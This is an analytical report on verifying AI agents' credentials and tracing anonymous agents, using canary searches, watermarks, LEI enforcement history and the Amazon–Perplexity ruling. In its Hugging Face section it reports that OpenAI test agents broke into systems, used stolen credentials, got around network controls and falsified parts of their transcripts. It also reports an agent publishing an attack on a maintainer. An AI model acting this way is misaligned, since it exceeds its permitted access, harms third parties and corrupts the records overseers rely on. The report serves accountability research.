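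Griffin and colleagues expect operators to issue and revoke agents' credentials frequently, perhaps even "on the fly", and warn that this will be difficult for systems that need an outside party to approve each new credential. The vLEI procedure for a company officer involves two live video calls. That is reasonable for a finance chief who stays for five years, but an operator could not repeat it for 400 sub-agents every morning. The operator would have to issue those credentials itself, under authority that an outside issuer had already checked.

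Different parts of the record can therefore have different update schedules. A yearly check may be enough for the company's name and address, but the finance chief's role needs updating when she leaves, and the agent's permissions need updating whenever the chain changes them.

The slower parts of the system can still disrupt the faster ones. Because a vLEI requires an LEI in good standing, the nearly 1.2 million companies with lapsed codes would have to renew before they could use one. If the restaurant chain's accounts department missed a $50 renewal, all the agents whose authority depended on that LEI could stop working.

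An LEI should keep identifying its company indefinitely, even after a missed deadline, since a regulator may need to read a ten-year-old trade report. An agent's identifier should be just as durable, so that an investigator can look up an agent that stopped running months ago. But the agent's permission to spend money should end automatically unless the chain extends it.

### Expiry and revocation

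The simplest way to limit an old permission is to make it expire early. If the chain gave each of its 100 purchasing copies a credential that lasted 15 minutes, a stolen one would be useless within that time, even if nobody noticed the theft. The chain would have to issue 9,600 credentials a day. A computer can do that easily, but it needs constant access to the signing key, which makes that key a more attractive target than one locked in a safe.

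Longer-lived credentials need a way to be revoked. The issuer records the revocation in its log, and the witnesses keep copies of the log. Revocation does not change the credential, so its signature remains valid, and a payment provider that checks only the signature will accept it. The provider has to check the log or a recent copy to learn of the revocation.

Revocation can stop one hijacked copy and spare the other 99 only if each copy has its own credential.

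### Stored and fresh answers

A payment provider can check a credential with the witnesses each time an agent tries to pay, or it can store the last result and reuse it. Reusing it is much faster, but the result may be out of date.

Suppose the provider keeps answers for an hour. At 10:00 it looks up the credentials of an agent that pays suppliers and finds them valid. At 10:10 a thief copies the agent's key. The chain notices at 10:20 and revokes the credential immediately, but the provider does not check again until 11:00. If the thief sends one £40,000 payment every six minutes, about six will go through after the revocation, a loss of £240,000. If the provider had kept answers for only five minutes, at most one of those six would have gone through.

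Faster checks shorten only the part of the attack that comes after the revocation. If the chain took three days to notice the theft, the thief's credential would stay officially valid all that time, and the provider's extra hour would hardly matter. A spending limit or an alert about unusual payments would help much more.

### What a fresh check costs

Griffin and colleagues estimate how long checking would take for about 28 million low-risk purchases a day in the United States, such as taxi rides and groceries, each made by an agent with a chain of about four credentials. If the provider has already stored the necessary keys and revocation data, it can check the whole chain in about a millisecond. If it has to fetch everything from the witnesses, the check takes several seconds. Fetching the data takes most of the extra time, since checking signatures is quick.

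The total depends on how often the provider can use a stored answer:

server-days = N × [h × w + (1 − h) × c] / 86,400

Here N is the number of transactions a day and h is the share that the provider checks with stored data. A stored check takes w seconds and a fresh one takes c seconds. One server-day is 86,400 seconds of work, which is what one server can do in 24 hours if it handles one check at a time.

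With 28 million transactions, a stored check of 0.001 seconds and a fresh check of five seconds, which is one reading of "several", the formula gives:

| Share of checks that use stored data | Server-days of work per day |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 |
| 99% | 17 |
| 95% | 81 |
| 50% | 810 |
| None | 1,620 |

When 95% of checks use stored answers, the one in 20 that need a fresh answer still take more than 99% of the checking time. Making stored checks faster would therefore save almost no time. The provider can save much more by storing answers for longer or by finding a quicker way to fetch new ones.

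The several-second figure is a workshop estimate, and Griffin and colleagues say somebody should measure the real cost. The formula probably overstates the number of machines, because a server waiting for a witness to reply can work on other checks, although the shopper would still wait the five seconds.

Griffin and colleagues conclude that checking is practical at this scale only if providers store answers. The table supports a weaker claim, because even 1,620 servers would be few for a payment system that handled 28 million purchases a day. The delay at the checkout may be a better reason to store answers than the cost of the computers.

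### Payments of a few cents

The cost matters more when the payments are tiny. x402 is a payment protocol that lets a program pay for data or other online services at the time of the request. According to figures from Base, a blockchain that carries these payments, it processed about 3.1 million of them in the 30 days to 29 May 2026, worth about $1.2 million in total, or an average of $0.39 each.

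Other counts are far higher than Base's, which covers a narrower set of agent payments. The protocol's public dashboard and the analytics firm Chainalysis report 72 to 75 million payments over a similar period, worth about $24 million. The average payment is a little over $0.30 on the larger count and similar on Base's.

Checking today's volume would be easy. Base's figure comes to about 103,000 payments a day, and running a fresh five-second check on each would take six server-days. For the larger count, the checks would take about 140 server-days.

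Griffin and colleagues are more worried about a future in which a million research agents each make 10,000 payments a day, or 10 billion in total. That is about 350 times as many as in the shopping example. Fresh checks would take nearly 580,000 server-days every day, and stored checks about 116. Griffin and colleagues argue that the cost of checking a payment could then approach or exceed its value.

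That depends on the size of the payment. At an assumed server cost of $10 a day, five seconds of server time cost about $0.0006. That is roughly 0.15% of a $0.39 payment, but more than half of a $0.001 payment. The argument therefore holds only for payments well below one cent, unless fresh checks cost far more than this.

Time could become a problem sooner. An agent that makes 10,000 payments a day makes one every 8.6 seconds on average, so a five-second check would take up more than half of each interval. A data seller could avoid most of this delay by checking the agent once, at the start of a session, and then selling it 1,000 items. The seller would rely on the stored result for the rest of the session, but if a thief took all 1,000 items, priced at $0.39 each, the seller would lose only $390.

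A provider could use the same reasoning to decide when a fresh check is worthwhile. Suppose that one stored answer in 100,000 is out of date and that every payment made on such an answer is a theft. A fresh check of a $0.39 payment would then prevent an average loss of $0.000004, far less than the $0.0006 the check costs. For a £40,000 payment, the average loss would be 40 pence, so the check would be well worth its cost. On these assumptions, the average loss equals the cost of the check when the payment is about $60. Thieves could respond by making many payments just below that threshold, so the provider would also need to track each agent's total spending.

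### Who sets the delay and who bears the loss

Regulators on the LEI's oversight committee set a maximum of one year between checks, and each country's rules determine whether a lapsed code is acceptable. Agents have no equivalent rule, and Griffin and colleagues leave open how old a stored answer may be.

Whoever runs the policy engine, the program that approves each payment, may end up deciding how long to store answers before checking again, because that party also pays for the checks. For a bank, a fresh check adds little to the compliance work it already does on a large payment. A network that handles billions of tiny payments has a much stronger incentive to store answers for as long as it can.

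If the restaurant chain bears all the losses, the network has an incentive to store answers for too long, because each extra hour saves it money and puts only the chain's money at risk. The chain could limit this risk by writing a condition into the mandate, for example that nobody may approve a payment above £1,000 based on an answer more than five minutes old. This would work only if providers agreed to read and follow such conditions.

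Another possibility is to divide the loss at the moment of revocation. The chain would bear anything stolen before then, since it is best able to protect the key and notice the theft. The provider would bear anything it paid out afterwards on a stored answer. In the supplier example, the provider would lose £240,000 because it had stored its answer for an hour, which would give it a good reason to check large payments more often. It would probably pass some of the cost on in its fees. Griffin and colleagues note that card liability rules already apply to consumer purchases, which is one reason they see these purchases as a natural place to start.

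Dividing the loss this way requires reliable times for both events. The revocation log can show when the chain withdrew the credential, but the provider also has to record when it last checked the log. Otherwise, after a theft, it could claim that it had checked a minute before the revocation.

An outage is harder to deal with because, while the log is unavailable, the provider has to choose between refusing legitimate payments and accepting a credential that may have been revoked. Hood's internet draft leaves that choice to the bank. A cautious provider might let the agent buy a few dollars' worth of data but hold the £40,000 supplier payment until the log is available again.

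## Tracing an agent that shows no identifier

A payment provider can turn away an agent that shows no credentials, but the victim of an attack has to work out afterwards who was responsible. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, faced this problem in July 2026. Agents compromised parts of its systems between 11 and 13 July, but nobody connected them with their operator, OpenAI, until 20 July.

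### How two investigations met

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that a victim can know a lot about an attack without knowing who was behind it. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events and reconstructed their order. It could tell that a system of autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which AI model they used, or even whether it was a provider's hosted model or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

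OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on 19 July. Staff linked the activity to an internal cybersecurity test, but at first nothing connected it with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's platform, and contacted Hugging Face again.

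The two companies then compared their evidence. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials while responding to the attack. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account on the third company's platform. The next day OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

Hugging Face therefore had at least one clue that pointed to OpenAI, but a server name is easy to overlook among 17,000 events. It contained the attack without knowing who operated the agent. However, it had reported the attack to law enforcement agencies, which would need the operator's name to take the case further.

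Identifying the company did not show which agents had taken part. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation, so the account of how the two inquiries connected comes from the companies.

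### Evidence in two places

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026), which describes a Chinese national identity system for agents, argues that to hold someone responsible, an investigator has to link the action to an agent and the agent to a legal person. It points out that someone can watch an anonymous actor in perfect detail and still have nobody to sue. Hugging Face was in roughly that position on 16 July.

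Different organisations usually hold the records needed for the two links, just as the mill and the model provider each saw only part of the flour order. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Who Owns This Agent?* The victim knows which accounts the agent used and where its network traffic came from, but not which model account was behind it. The model provider knows which account is behind each session, but it may be handling a huge number of sessions at once and cannot tell which one caused the harm.

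Suppose an unknown agent asks the flour mill's online order desk for a new quote every 20 seconds, and real customers cannot get through. The mill would not know which model provider to complain to, and a complaint that "an agent keeps asking us for flour prices" would not help the provider find the right session.

### Planting a signal

Chocron and colleagues propose to connect the two sets of records by putting something distinctive in front of the agent. They call it a canary. An authorised body, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, runs the search on the victim's behalf. For the mill, it would go like this:

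1. The authorised body has the mill include a new quote number, FQ-83KD71ZP, in its next reply.
2. It notes that the agent received the reply at 10:42, and allows a minute on either side for delays and differences between clocks.
3. It sends the quote number and the time window to every participating model provider.
4. Each provider searches its own records for sessions in which the quote number went into a model between 10:41 and 10:43.
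5. The provider with a match identifies the account. It can warn the operator, slow the agent down or suspend the account, or it can give the details to the authorised body for an investigation.

The provider runs the search internally, so the authorised body does not read other customers' sessions. Operators do not have to register their agents in advance, and the method works without their cooperation.

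The mill's case is easy because the agent keeps coming back. If an agent never accepts messages, the authorised body has to guess where it will go next and leave the canary there, with a way to record when the agent reads it. If the guess is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it does not implicate anyone else.

A random code of eight characters, drawn from 26 letters and ten digits, has about 2.8 trillion possible values, so it is extremely unlikely to appear in another session by chance. In tests by Chocron and colleagues, searches recovered every reference code planted in a conversation. The main difficulty is getting the code into the provider's records intact. A voice agent's software may transcribe it incorrectly, and an agent that summarises a web page may leave it out. Still, when a language model extracted the content of web pages, it preserved more than 60% of the copies of each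 visible code charted in the paper.

Chocron and colleagues accept as a canary any piece of the agent's input that is long enough and unique within the time window. If the mill already puts a unique order number on every confirmation, that number might work for an order placed yesterday, as long as the agent read the confirmation and the provider still has the record.

Investigators have already searched a provider's records for an unknown person's text, though without planting anything. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, describes an undercover American agent's chats with the administrator of several child-abuse sites. The administrator mentioned using ChatGPT and quoted some of his prompts and the replies. Investigators then used a warrant to ask OpenAI whose account they came from, and OpenAI apparently answered with a spreadsheet of data.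 Pfefferkorn thinks a false match was highly unlikely because the warrant specified the prompts and long replies.

### Matching on meaning

When an exact code might not survive, the authorised body can plant features of meaning or style instead. In a conversation, the mill's replies might sound apologetic, mention the weather and answer a question with another question. Some of these features could survive in a summary that drops the exact words.

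Each feature is common, so the provider looks for a combination. The authorised body picks a few features at random from a long list and keeps its choice secret from the operator. The provider then runs a classifier, a program that estimates which features each session contains. A session matches if it contains at least a fixed number of the chosen features.

If each of five features appears independently in 10% of ordinary sessions, a search for one feature would match 2,000 of 20,000 such sessions, but a search for at least three would match only about 170. Real features are not independent. An apologetic reply is more likely to mention a delay, for example, so the false-match rate has to be measured in tests.

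Chocron and colleagues tested three kinds of agent. For conversations, they generated 200,000 exchanges about everyday tasks with a small language model. For web agents, they used real English web pages, planting features in 10,000 of them and leaving about 200,000 unmarked. For cyber agents, they had an agent attempt 15 purpose-built security puzzles in an isolated environment. These are the results with five planted features and no attempt at evasion:

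| Type of agent | Features needed for a match | Marked cases recovered | Unmarked cases falsely matched | Unmarked cases tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% | 180,000 |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% | About 200,000 |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% | 150 |

The provider can reduce false matches by requiring more features, but it then misses more of the sessions it is looking for. When the web search required all five features, false matches fell from 10.6% to 2.0%, and recovery fell from 96.9% to 86.3%.

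The cyber figures are the least certain because they include only 150 unmarked sessions, so one more false match would raise the false-match rate by about 0.7 percentage points. The marked web and cyber texts were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more evidence and may explain some of the high recovery. None of the tests used a provider's real customer records, which would contain a far wider mix of sessions.

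Operators who know about the method and try to evade it can lower recovery in some settings, but their agents also perform worse.

### Three hundred wrong candidates

A false-match rate of 1.5% sounds low, but the provider applies it to every session in the time window. The expected numbers are simple to work out:

wrong candidates = N × f

chance that a given candidate is right ≈ r / (r + N × f)

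Here N is the number of unrelated sessions, f is the false-match rate and r is the share of marked sessions that the search finds.

Suppose 20,000 sessions are active while the mill's agent reads the planted reply. With the conversation settings in the table, the search produces about 300 wrong candidates and, usually, the right one. Each candidate has about a 1 in 310 chance of being the agent that flooded the mill. The web settings would produce about 2,120 wrong candidates.

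Chocron and colleagues also report a stricter search for conversations, which required at least six of nine planted features for a match. It recovered 79.0% of marked conversations and falsely matched 0.20% of the others. Among 20,000 sessions, that gives about 40 false matches, so each candidate has about a 1 in 50 chance of being right. The search would also miss the right session about one time in five, and every operator on the list would then be innocent.

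The number of sessions matters as much as the accuracy of the classifier. Pfefferkorn put ChatGPT's users at about 800 million in October 2025. If each user started one session a week, and the sessions were evenly spread, there would be nearly 80,000 new sessions every minute. Agents that call a model through a developer account are a different population, but a large provider could easily have more than 20,000 sessions in a two-minute window.

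False matches would also fall disproportionately on large operators. At a rate of 1.5%, an operator with one session in the window has a 1.5% chance of a false match, while an operator with 100 sessions has a 78% chance of at least one, if the matches are independent. A company that runs a busy customer-service agent could therefore turn up in searches repeatedly without having done anything wrong.

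Repeating the search would help if the agent stayed in contact. The authorised body could plant a fresh set of features an hour later and keep only the sessions that matched both times. If false matches were independent, the 300 wrong candidates would shrink to about five after the second search and probably to none after the third. Recovery would fall from 96.4% to about 93% and then 90%. In practice the list would probably shrink more slowly, because some unrelated sessions would match repeatedly when their content resembled the mill's.

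### Why a match is only a lead

An exact code avoids nearly all of the chance matches, but it can still lead to the wrong person, because someone else may have put the same text into a model. For example, an employee of the mill might paste the strange exchange into a chatbot to ask about it. If this happened within the time window, the provider would also find FQ-83KD71ZP in the employee's account.

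Hugging Face's response shows that this problem is realistic. To analyse the attack, the company first submitted the attacker's commands to commercial AI models, whose safety filters blocked the requests. If those commands had contained a canary, a search with a wide enough window could have led investigators to Hugging Face, the victim.

The account holder may also not be the culprit. A thief may have stolen the account, or a web page with hidden instructions may have hijacked the agent. The account could also belong to a software company that resells access to the model to the customer running the agent. A trace can even end at a definite person who is only a front for the one responsible, as He and colleagues point out about legal identity. For example, Golden Sheaf, the shell company with the flawless LEI record, could open an account with a model provider.

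The provider's records of what the agent did can also be wrong. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, though always on a small scale. The falsified entries concerned the commands the agents had run, so they cast more doubt on what the agents did than on who was operating them.

Other evidence can turn a lead into a reliable identification. The mill has a copy of every message the agent sent, and the provider has the replies its model produced. If one candidate session contains the agent's messages at the right times, the match is not plausibly a coincidence. The provider could rule out most of the 300 candidates this way, but its staff or software would have to look through innocent customers' sessions.

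The match needs to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. Warning the wrong operator does little harm, but wrongly suspending an account could stop a restaurant chain from ordering food for 100 kitchens. Chocron and colleagues recommend that only authorised parties make requests, that providers log those requests, and that someone review each match before acting on it.

An authorised body that wants a name also faces a legal obstacle. OpenAI (2025) requires a subpoena, court order, search warrant or equivalent before it gives user data to American authorities, except in emergencies. According to Pfefferkorn, OpenAI's policy also requires a request to contain enough information to "unambiguously identify" the accounts. A request based on a search that produced 300 candidates would not meet that standard.

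The request is simpler when investigators already have a suspect. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) describes an FBI warrant to the AI company xAI for the prompts of a user whose identity the FBI knew. A search by time window starts without a known user. Its nearest legal parallel is a geofence warrant, with which police ask a company whose phones were near a certain place at a certain time. Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) summarises a US Supreme Court decision on one such warrant, issued in the investigation of a credit union robbery in Virginia. On 29 June 2026 the Court held that police carry out a search when they obtain a person's location history from a company. It left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was reasonable, so the decision does not settle how broad such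 a request may be.

### Missing records and private machines

A provider can search only the records it keeps. OpenAI's developer documentation says that it normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Approved customers can have their content excluded from these logs. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company keeps neither prompts nor replies for eligible customers once it has processed a request. If the agent at the mill's order desk belonged to such a customer, OpenAI would have no text to search for the quote number.

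Providers differ in whether they keep customers' text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for business customers who use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was testing a system meant to detect misuse across several interactions without keeping the text. Such a system might flag an abusive customer, but an investigator could not search the deleted text for a code. Customers have good privacy reasons to want their text deleted, so this gap in tracing is unlikely to close.

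Even 30 days may not be enough. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared findings nine days after the first compromise, but a company that discovers a fraud in its annual accounts would be too late.

The method also works only if the right provider takes part. In 2026 an agent wrote and published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code for a widely used software library. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh's own account on The Shamblog, reports that the operator later said the agent had switched between models from several providers, so no company saw all of its activity. A canary could still have led to the account in use when the agent read it, but only if that provider had agreed to search.

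Companies that host models would also have to search their own internal use. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were part of an OpenAI test, so a search limited to customer accounts would have missed them.

The biggest gap in tracing is still agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because no provider has records to search. An attacker could run an open-weight model this way, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the attack with GLM-5.2 after the commercial models refused its requests. None of the data in that analysis left Hugging Face's systems.

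Agents that run on open-weight models can sometimes be traced. Services such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host these models for customers and have account records, so they could take part in a search. The search would not cover operators who host a model themselves, whichever model they choose.

Chocron and colleagues expect many malicious operators to keep using hosted models because they are convenient and more capable. They cite a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code against roughly 30 targets, and a lone operator who broke into Mexican government bodies with the help of two companies' models. These cases show that serious attackers use hosted models, but we can't tell from them how many avoid hosted models, because attacks that leave no trace with a provider are less likely to appear in such reports.

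### Ordinary investigation and watermarks

Without a canary, investigators can still trace an agent the way they trace a human criminal. They can follow payments, ask websites for account records, and ask internet providers who was using a particular IP address. These methods also work on self-hosted agents, which still need network connections and may have to pay for things.

Chocron and colleagues accept that this is good enough for a single incident, but they worry about the number of incidents, since each one needs its own investigation across several organisations. They draw a comparison with the US database of software vulnerabilities, whose staff processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. The comparison makes the worry plausible, but it does not show how many agent incidents will be serious enough to need an investigation.

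An internet address may also fail to identify a particular agent. Chan and colleagues note that addresses can change and that several people may share one. In Shambaugh's case, the operator eventually came forward, but anonymously. Shambaugh learned something about how the agent worked and why it existed, but had no legal name he could use to pursue the operator.

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider hides in the text its model writes. In the best-known method, the model splits its vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists before choosing each word, and then favours green words. If the lists are equal in size, 200 words of text without a watermark should contain about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text with 150 green words would be about seven standard deviations above the average, which is very strong evidence of a watermark.

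The mill could use a watermark to find out which provider's model wrote the requests for quotes. But all of that provider's customers use the same model, so the watermark would not show which account was responsible. Rewriting the text can also remove the watermark. The authorised body might best use it to decide which provider to ask first.

### What a carried identifier would add

An identifier that the agent presents at the start would save much of this work, though what it adds depends on the method:

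| Method | What it can find | What an identifier would add |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary investigation | The operator, if the trail of records holds | A name to check at the start |
| Watermark | The model that wrote the text | The operator who was using the model |
| Canary search | An account with a model provider | An answer without planting a signal or searching stored text |

An agent ID helps most when the operator is careless but honest. If the agent at the order desk had carried a verified link to its operator, the mill could have called the company within minutes and asked it to stop the agent. An agent ID would also help two victims discover that the same agent had troubled them both, whereas a canary shows only who was behind the interaction in which someone planted it.

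An identifier works as evidence only if it is attached to the action in dispute. He and colleagues describe options ranging from one signed proof per session to a signature on every message. If the agent proves its identity only when it connects, the mill can show that the agent was present but may find it harder to prove which requests the agent sent. Signing every message gives stronger evidence but also makes the agent's activity easier to follow over time.

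It is less clear that identifiers would have helped Hugging Face. If the attack traffic had carried OpenAI's name, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI on the first day instead of waiting until 20 July. But the agents were using other people's credentials and routing some of their activity through outside services, where an identifier could easily have been lost. They had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, so an identifier they could remove would have been little use. Only an identifier added by OpenAI's network, outside the agents' control, would have had much chance of surviving, and the agents had already got around other controls on that network.

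A criminal operator would leave out the identifier or use a stolen one. A canary search could expose the theft, because the account it found would not belong to the company named in the credential. In that case, the two methods work best together, because the provider's records can be used to check the identifier.

An identifier could link a self-hosted agent to its operator, which no model provider can do. The operator would have to choose to give the agent one, perhaps because a bank or marketplace refused to deal with the agent otherwise. The mill could demand an identifier before giving a quote, but Hugging Face could not make an intruder show one.

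## Enforcement and responsibility

If the flour mill refuses to deal with agents that have no identifier, their operators can order from another mill, so one seller's refusal has almost no effect on them. LEI rules had more force because they made every regulated firm in a market simultaneously refuse to deal with parties that had no LEI.

The consequences of a company lacking a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) depended on the rule. A European broker could not execute the company's trade, and an Indian bank could not renew its large loan. Some derivatives rules allowed the trade to go ahead, but the reporting system would reject the trade report. In each case, the regulator dealt with a broker or bank it already supervised and left that firm to deal with the company.

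### "No LEI, no trade"

The European rule was part of MiFID II, a package of securities laws that took effect on 3 January 2018. Investment firms such as brokers had to report their trades and use an LEI to identify every client that was a legal person. McCann FitzGerald's *LEI Requirements under MiFID II Delayed*, a law firm's briefing, explains that a firm could not provide a service that required a report until it had the client's LEI. This applied wherever the client was based, so a Brazilian restaurant chain that wanted to sell shares through a broker in Frankfurt needed an LEI, although no Brazilian rule required one.

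In 2017 GLEIF warned, in a statement carried by Mondo Visione, that companies that waited until the fourth quarter might not get a code in time. Issuers still assigned 77% of that year's almost 500,000 new codes in the last three months, according to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q4 2017* (2018). The total reached about 953,000, compared with a forecast of 710,000. The British Virgin Islands, which are outside the EU, had some of the fastest growth.

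According to slides by GLEIF (2018), issuers assigned an average of 4,214 new codes a day during the rush, about 14 times the usual 303. On the busiest days, they assigned more than 10,000.

| Period | New LEIs |
|---|---|
| October 2017 | 105,525 |
| November 2017 | 118,195 |
| December 2017 | 163,059 |
| January to March 2018 | 167,353 |
| April to June 2018 | about 71,300 |
| July to September 2018 | about 56,800 |

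### The six-month relief

The rush was still not enough. The broker had the legal duty, but only the client could apply for the code or authorize someone else to do so. If a client ignored its broker's letters, the broker had to either break the rule or lose the business.

On 20 December 2017, two weeks before the deadline, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA, 2017) relaxed the EU's LEI requirement because it had learned that some investment firms would not get codes from all their clients in time. For six months, a broker could serve a client without an LEI if it first collected the documents needed to apply for one on the client's behalf. Trading venues had to identify the issuer of every security they listed, but ESMA temporarily let them report their own LEI when an issuer outside the EU had none.

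The relief also required changes to regulators' software, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority temporarily amended one of the checks in its reporting system. Once the relief ended, regulators checked that the client had registered its LEI no later than the day of the trade, according to the Swedish regulator Finansinspektionen's notice *Esma publishes new information regarding the LEI requirements under MiFIR* (2018). A broker that traded for a client on 10 July would therefore fail the check if the client's LEI was registered on 14 July.

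ESMA confirmed in *MiFID II temporary period for LEIs to end in July 2018* (2018) that 2 July would be the last day of the temporary period. It said that LEI coverage had risen enough that nobody needed an extension, and that national authorities would move from monitoring to supervisory action. McDowell reported in *MiFID II LEI grace period to end on 2 July* that the trade press still regarded the rule as controversial.

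There was no second rush to register before the relief expired. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q1 2018* (2018) shows that many latecomers registered in the first three months of the relief, and its *Global LEI System Business Report Q3 2018* (2018) shows that registrations were falling by the time it expired. The relief's condition probably helped. Clients had to hand over their documents before they could trade, so they applied when they next needed their broker rather than all at once in June.

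These figures are strong evidence that the threat of refusal worked. But they count only the companies that registered, so they don't show how often brokers turned companies away after 2 July.

The speed may have lowered data quality, though the evidence is weak. In February 2018 GLEIF praised the "very high level of data quality" during the surge. A few months later the largest issuer, which managed about a third of all codes, downgraded a significant number of its older records from fully corroborated to "entity-supplied only". According to GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report Q4 2018* (2019), this cut the fully corroborated share of the whole system from 84.6% to 76.1% in one quarter. GLEIF does not link the downgrade to the surge, and some of the records may have been much older.

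### Fines for bad reports

A firm that files reports with wrong or missing identifiers can also be fined. In September 2017 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission ordered two Citi companies to pay $550,000 for failing to report LEIs properly for swaps, a type of derivative, and failing to supervise that reporting. Citi later had LEIs for all of its own companies, but having them earlier would not have prevented these failures, because a bank also has to report the right LEIs for its trades.

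In March 2019, the FCA imposed a much larger fine of £27.6 million on the Swiss bank UBS for errors in 135.8 million transaction reports from 2007 to 2017. UBS had given incomplete or inaccurate information about 86.7 million trades and had reported 49.1 million that did not need a report. The errors went well beyond identifiers, and most came before Europe's LEI rule, so the case shows how regulators punish bad reports in general.

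The fine works out at about 20 pence per report. That would not worry a bank that made one mistake, but a computer with a wrong setting repeats the mistake on every trade. Small penalties per report could add up in the same way for a company running thousands of agents.

In both cases the regulator fined the bank that sent the reports and did not pursue its clients.

### Who could refuse an agent

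Brokers were good enforcers because clients could not reach the market without them. A broker could look up a code in GLEIF's free database in seconds, and could lose its licence if it failed to do so.

According to the Financial Stability Board, several financial institutions and trade associations had asked authorities to require the LEI and its renewal. They expected lower costs. A common rule also protects careful firms, because a bank that demands a code on its own initiative may lose customers to banks that do not. The Board found that adoption was most successful where regulators required the code as part of an international effort or across several markets in one region. Under the European rule, for example, a client could not avoid the requirement by moving from a German broker to a French one.

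Several kinds of company could play the broker's part for agents, but few of them have a regulator that checks whether they know their customers:

| Intermediary | What it can refuse | Must it already identify customers? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank or payment network | A payment | Banks must, under money-laundering rules | Agents that do harm without paying |
| Model provider | Access to the model | Generally not | Agents that run on a downloaded model |
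| Cloud host | Rented computers | Generally not | Agents on private machines |
| Website or marketplace | A page, login or order | Some must identify business sellers | Agents it mistakes for people |

Banks, which a regulator already supervises, are most similar to the European brokers. Cloud hosts are in a weaker position because they know who pays for a computer but usually not what the customer's program is doing. A host therefore could not easily tell an agent from an accounting system. But it could ask every customer for a legal identity, and shut down a machine after someone else had traced an attack to it.

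A law can require websites to check identities. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires most online marketplaces to collect a business seller's name, address and registration details before letting it sell to consumers. The Act has no equivalent requirement for a buyer's agent, so a marketplace could check the flour mill's identity without asking who was behind the orders it received.

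Some agents use no intermediary that could reasonably refuse to serve them. If someone runs a downloaded model at home and uses it to send abusive messages, the internet provider carries them without checking which program produced them. There is also no intermediary when a company builds, hosts and runs an agent itself. OpenAI was in this position in the Hugging Face attack, where it was both the model provider and the operator.

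### Amazon and the unlabelled shopper

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity tested whether a website could force an agent to identify itself. Perplexity's Comet is a web browser with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store. According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to identify the assistant in its user-agent string, the line in a web request that names the software sending it. Amazon could have used that information to block the assistant.

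PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* gives Amazon's account of what followed. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September and sued on 4 November. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person.

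A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026. Within days, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the injunction on hold before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The court threw out the injunction on 4 August.

The decision depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. The court held that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is only a tool. Comet's assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers return instructions for navigating the page. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's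 AI shopping agent*, reports that the court found the clearest account of how Comet works in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital-rights group, filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The judges concluded that the shopper accessed the store. Amazon's claim under California's computer-crime law failed for the same reason.

The court also worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary people who used an AI browser. But it limited its decision to the meaning of "access" on these facts. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as saying they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, and the result might be different for an agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's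 own servers. The court noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive" agents enter their systems (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

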